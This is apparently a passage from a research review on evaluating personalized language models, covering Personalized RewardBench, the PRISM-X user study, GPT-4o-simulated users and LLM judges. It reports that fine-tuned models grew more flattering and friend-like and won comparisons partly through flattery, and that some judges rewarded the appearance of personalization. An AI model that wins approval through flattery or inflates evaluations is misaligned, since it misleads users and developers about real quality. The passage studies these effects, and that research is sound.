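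### Responses written to fit a person's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on pairs of responses, only one of which meets a person's needs. (Ryan and colleagues' similarly named PersonalRewardBench uses real choices instead.) The questions come from a dataset that lists what each asker wanted an answer to cover. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response meant to meet these criteria and another meant to avoid them. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the criteria on a five-point scale, giving the first type 4.8 to 4.9 and the second 1.4 to 1.5.

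Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%, but it may have had an advantage because it had written the responses. The general-purpose models in this comparison made their predictions without any information about the user, and Ma and colleagues attribute their accuracy to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Differences in general quality may also have contributed, because annotators rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

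Personalized reward models scored between 49% and 68% after fine-tuning, often worse than general-purpose ones. Each user in the benchmark has only one question, so there are no earlier comparisons to learn from, and the benchmark isn't a fair test of learning from past choices.

Unlike Rezk and colleagues, the team found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicted how well it improved a language model's responses. However, they judged those responses by the same kind of personal criteria that had defined the pairs, which made a close relationship more likely.

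### Letting users judge for themselves

The most direct test is to have people compare models without telling them which one has adapted to them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did this with 530 of the original PRISM participants, two years after they had made their choices. The participants compared four models:

- The base model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.
- The pooled model was the base model after fine-tuning on everyone's PRISM comparisons together.
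- The personalized model learned from the same comparisons with P-RLHF, which adds a learned vector for each user.
- The prompted model received a description of the participant's demographics, in half the cases with a summary of their past preferences. It used either the base model or a 70-billion-parameter version.

Participants wrote a prompt, saw all four responses side by side and picked the one they liked best. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them. Each person did this four times, on different subjects:

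| Model | Picked after the first response | Average length of first response |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Based on the fitted odds, the personalized model would beat the base model in about 59% of direct comparisons, and the pooled model would do so in about 57%. The personalized model would beat the pooled one in only about 53%, a lead at the edge of statistical significance. After the full conversations, there was no significant difference in how often participants ranked the two models first. On a rating scale from 0 to 100, the personalized model led by a statistically significant 1.5 points.

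Singh and colleagues also asked participants to choose by their own preferences. Neither their study of FSPO nor the volunteer study of PReF could show how much of the benefit came from adapting to the individual. PRISM-X could show this, and most of the improvement it measured came from preference training in general rather than from adapting to the individual.

Length also accounts for part of the improvement. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favorite by 1.57, so an extra 49 characters would raise those odds by about 25%. The pooled model's odds were 31% higher than the base model's, and the personalized model's were 46% higher. After adjusting for length, Kirk and colleagues found that the personalized model kept a significant lead over the base model, but much of the pooled model's lead disappeared.

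Fine-tuning made the models more specific, but also more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with each of these traits, even among responses of similar length. A model can therefore win such a test partly through flattery, and a few minutes of conversation can't show whether people would still be glad to have the model after months of use.

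Adapting to individuals may have added so little because most PRISM participants had supplied only a couple of dozen comparisons. The pooled model may also have learned which responses suit which topics, which would already have helped people who kept asking about the same things. Outdated preferences are a less likely reason. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that it still applied, though their choices could have changed more than their stated wishes.

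The prompted model's poor result doesn't contradict the success of in-context learning on Pref-LaMP. Its input described the person instead of listing past comparisons, and its short responses account for most of its disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues also say they did not optimize the prompts and that stronger models would probably use them better.

### Simulated users and automatic judges

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their demographics and self-descriptions. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants had. When they ranked the participants' conversations instead, they put the pooled model ahead of the personalized one. Simulated users can apparently detect large average differences between models, but are unreliable for differences as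 small as the one personalization made.

The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. They identified a participant's favorite of the four models 40.1% of the time when they read the participant's conversations and 32.3% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favorite 68.8% of the time, which shows that their choices were far from random, although a same-session comparison isn't equivalent to a retest after several days like the one in the memory study.

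The order of the models also strongly affected the simulated users' rankings. In their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. For real participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Random ordering prevents this bias from favoring one model overall, but the bias still makes each simulated choice less informative about the person. GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by then, and better simulators might come closer to real participants.

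Many studies also use language models to judge personalized responses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared five such judges with three human annotators. A language model extracted facts about real users from their conversations, and the annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Each of the five models then wrote one response with these facts and one without them. On a scale where 3 means no preference and 5 means a strong preference for the personalized response, the annotators' ratings averaged 3.18, while the automatic judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones.

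The automatic judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' average at only 0.11 to 0.38. But the annotators didn't agree closely with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.33 between pairs. At that level of agreement, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The best automatic judge was therefore not much worse than another person at telling which responses were better, but it also overstated the benefit of personalization the most.

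Some judges seem to reward the appearance of personalization. Several open-weight models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an opening reference to the user's interest in machine learning. These mentions made almost no difference to the annotators, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores to responses that included them. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own responses also tended to reward them more as judges, so a developer who uses the same model to write and judge responses may get inflated results.

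The annotators were also judging for users they had never met. Their ratings can show that a response seems forced or irrelevant to an outsider, but only the user can say whether it was better for them.
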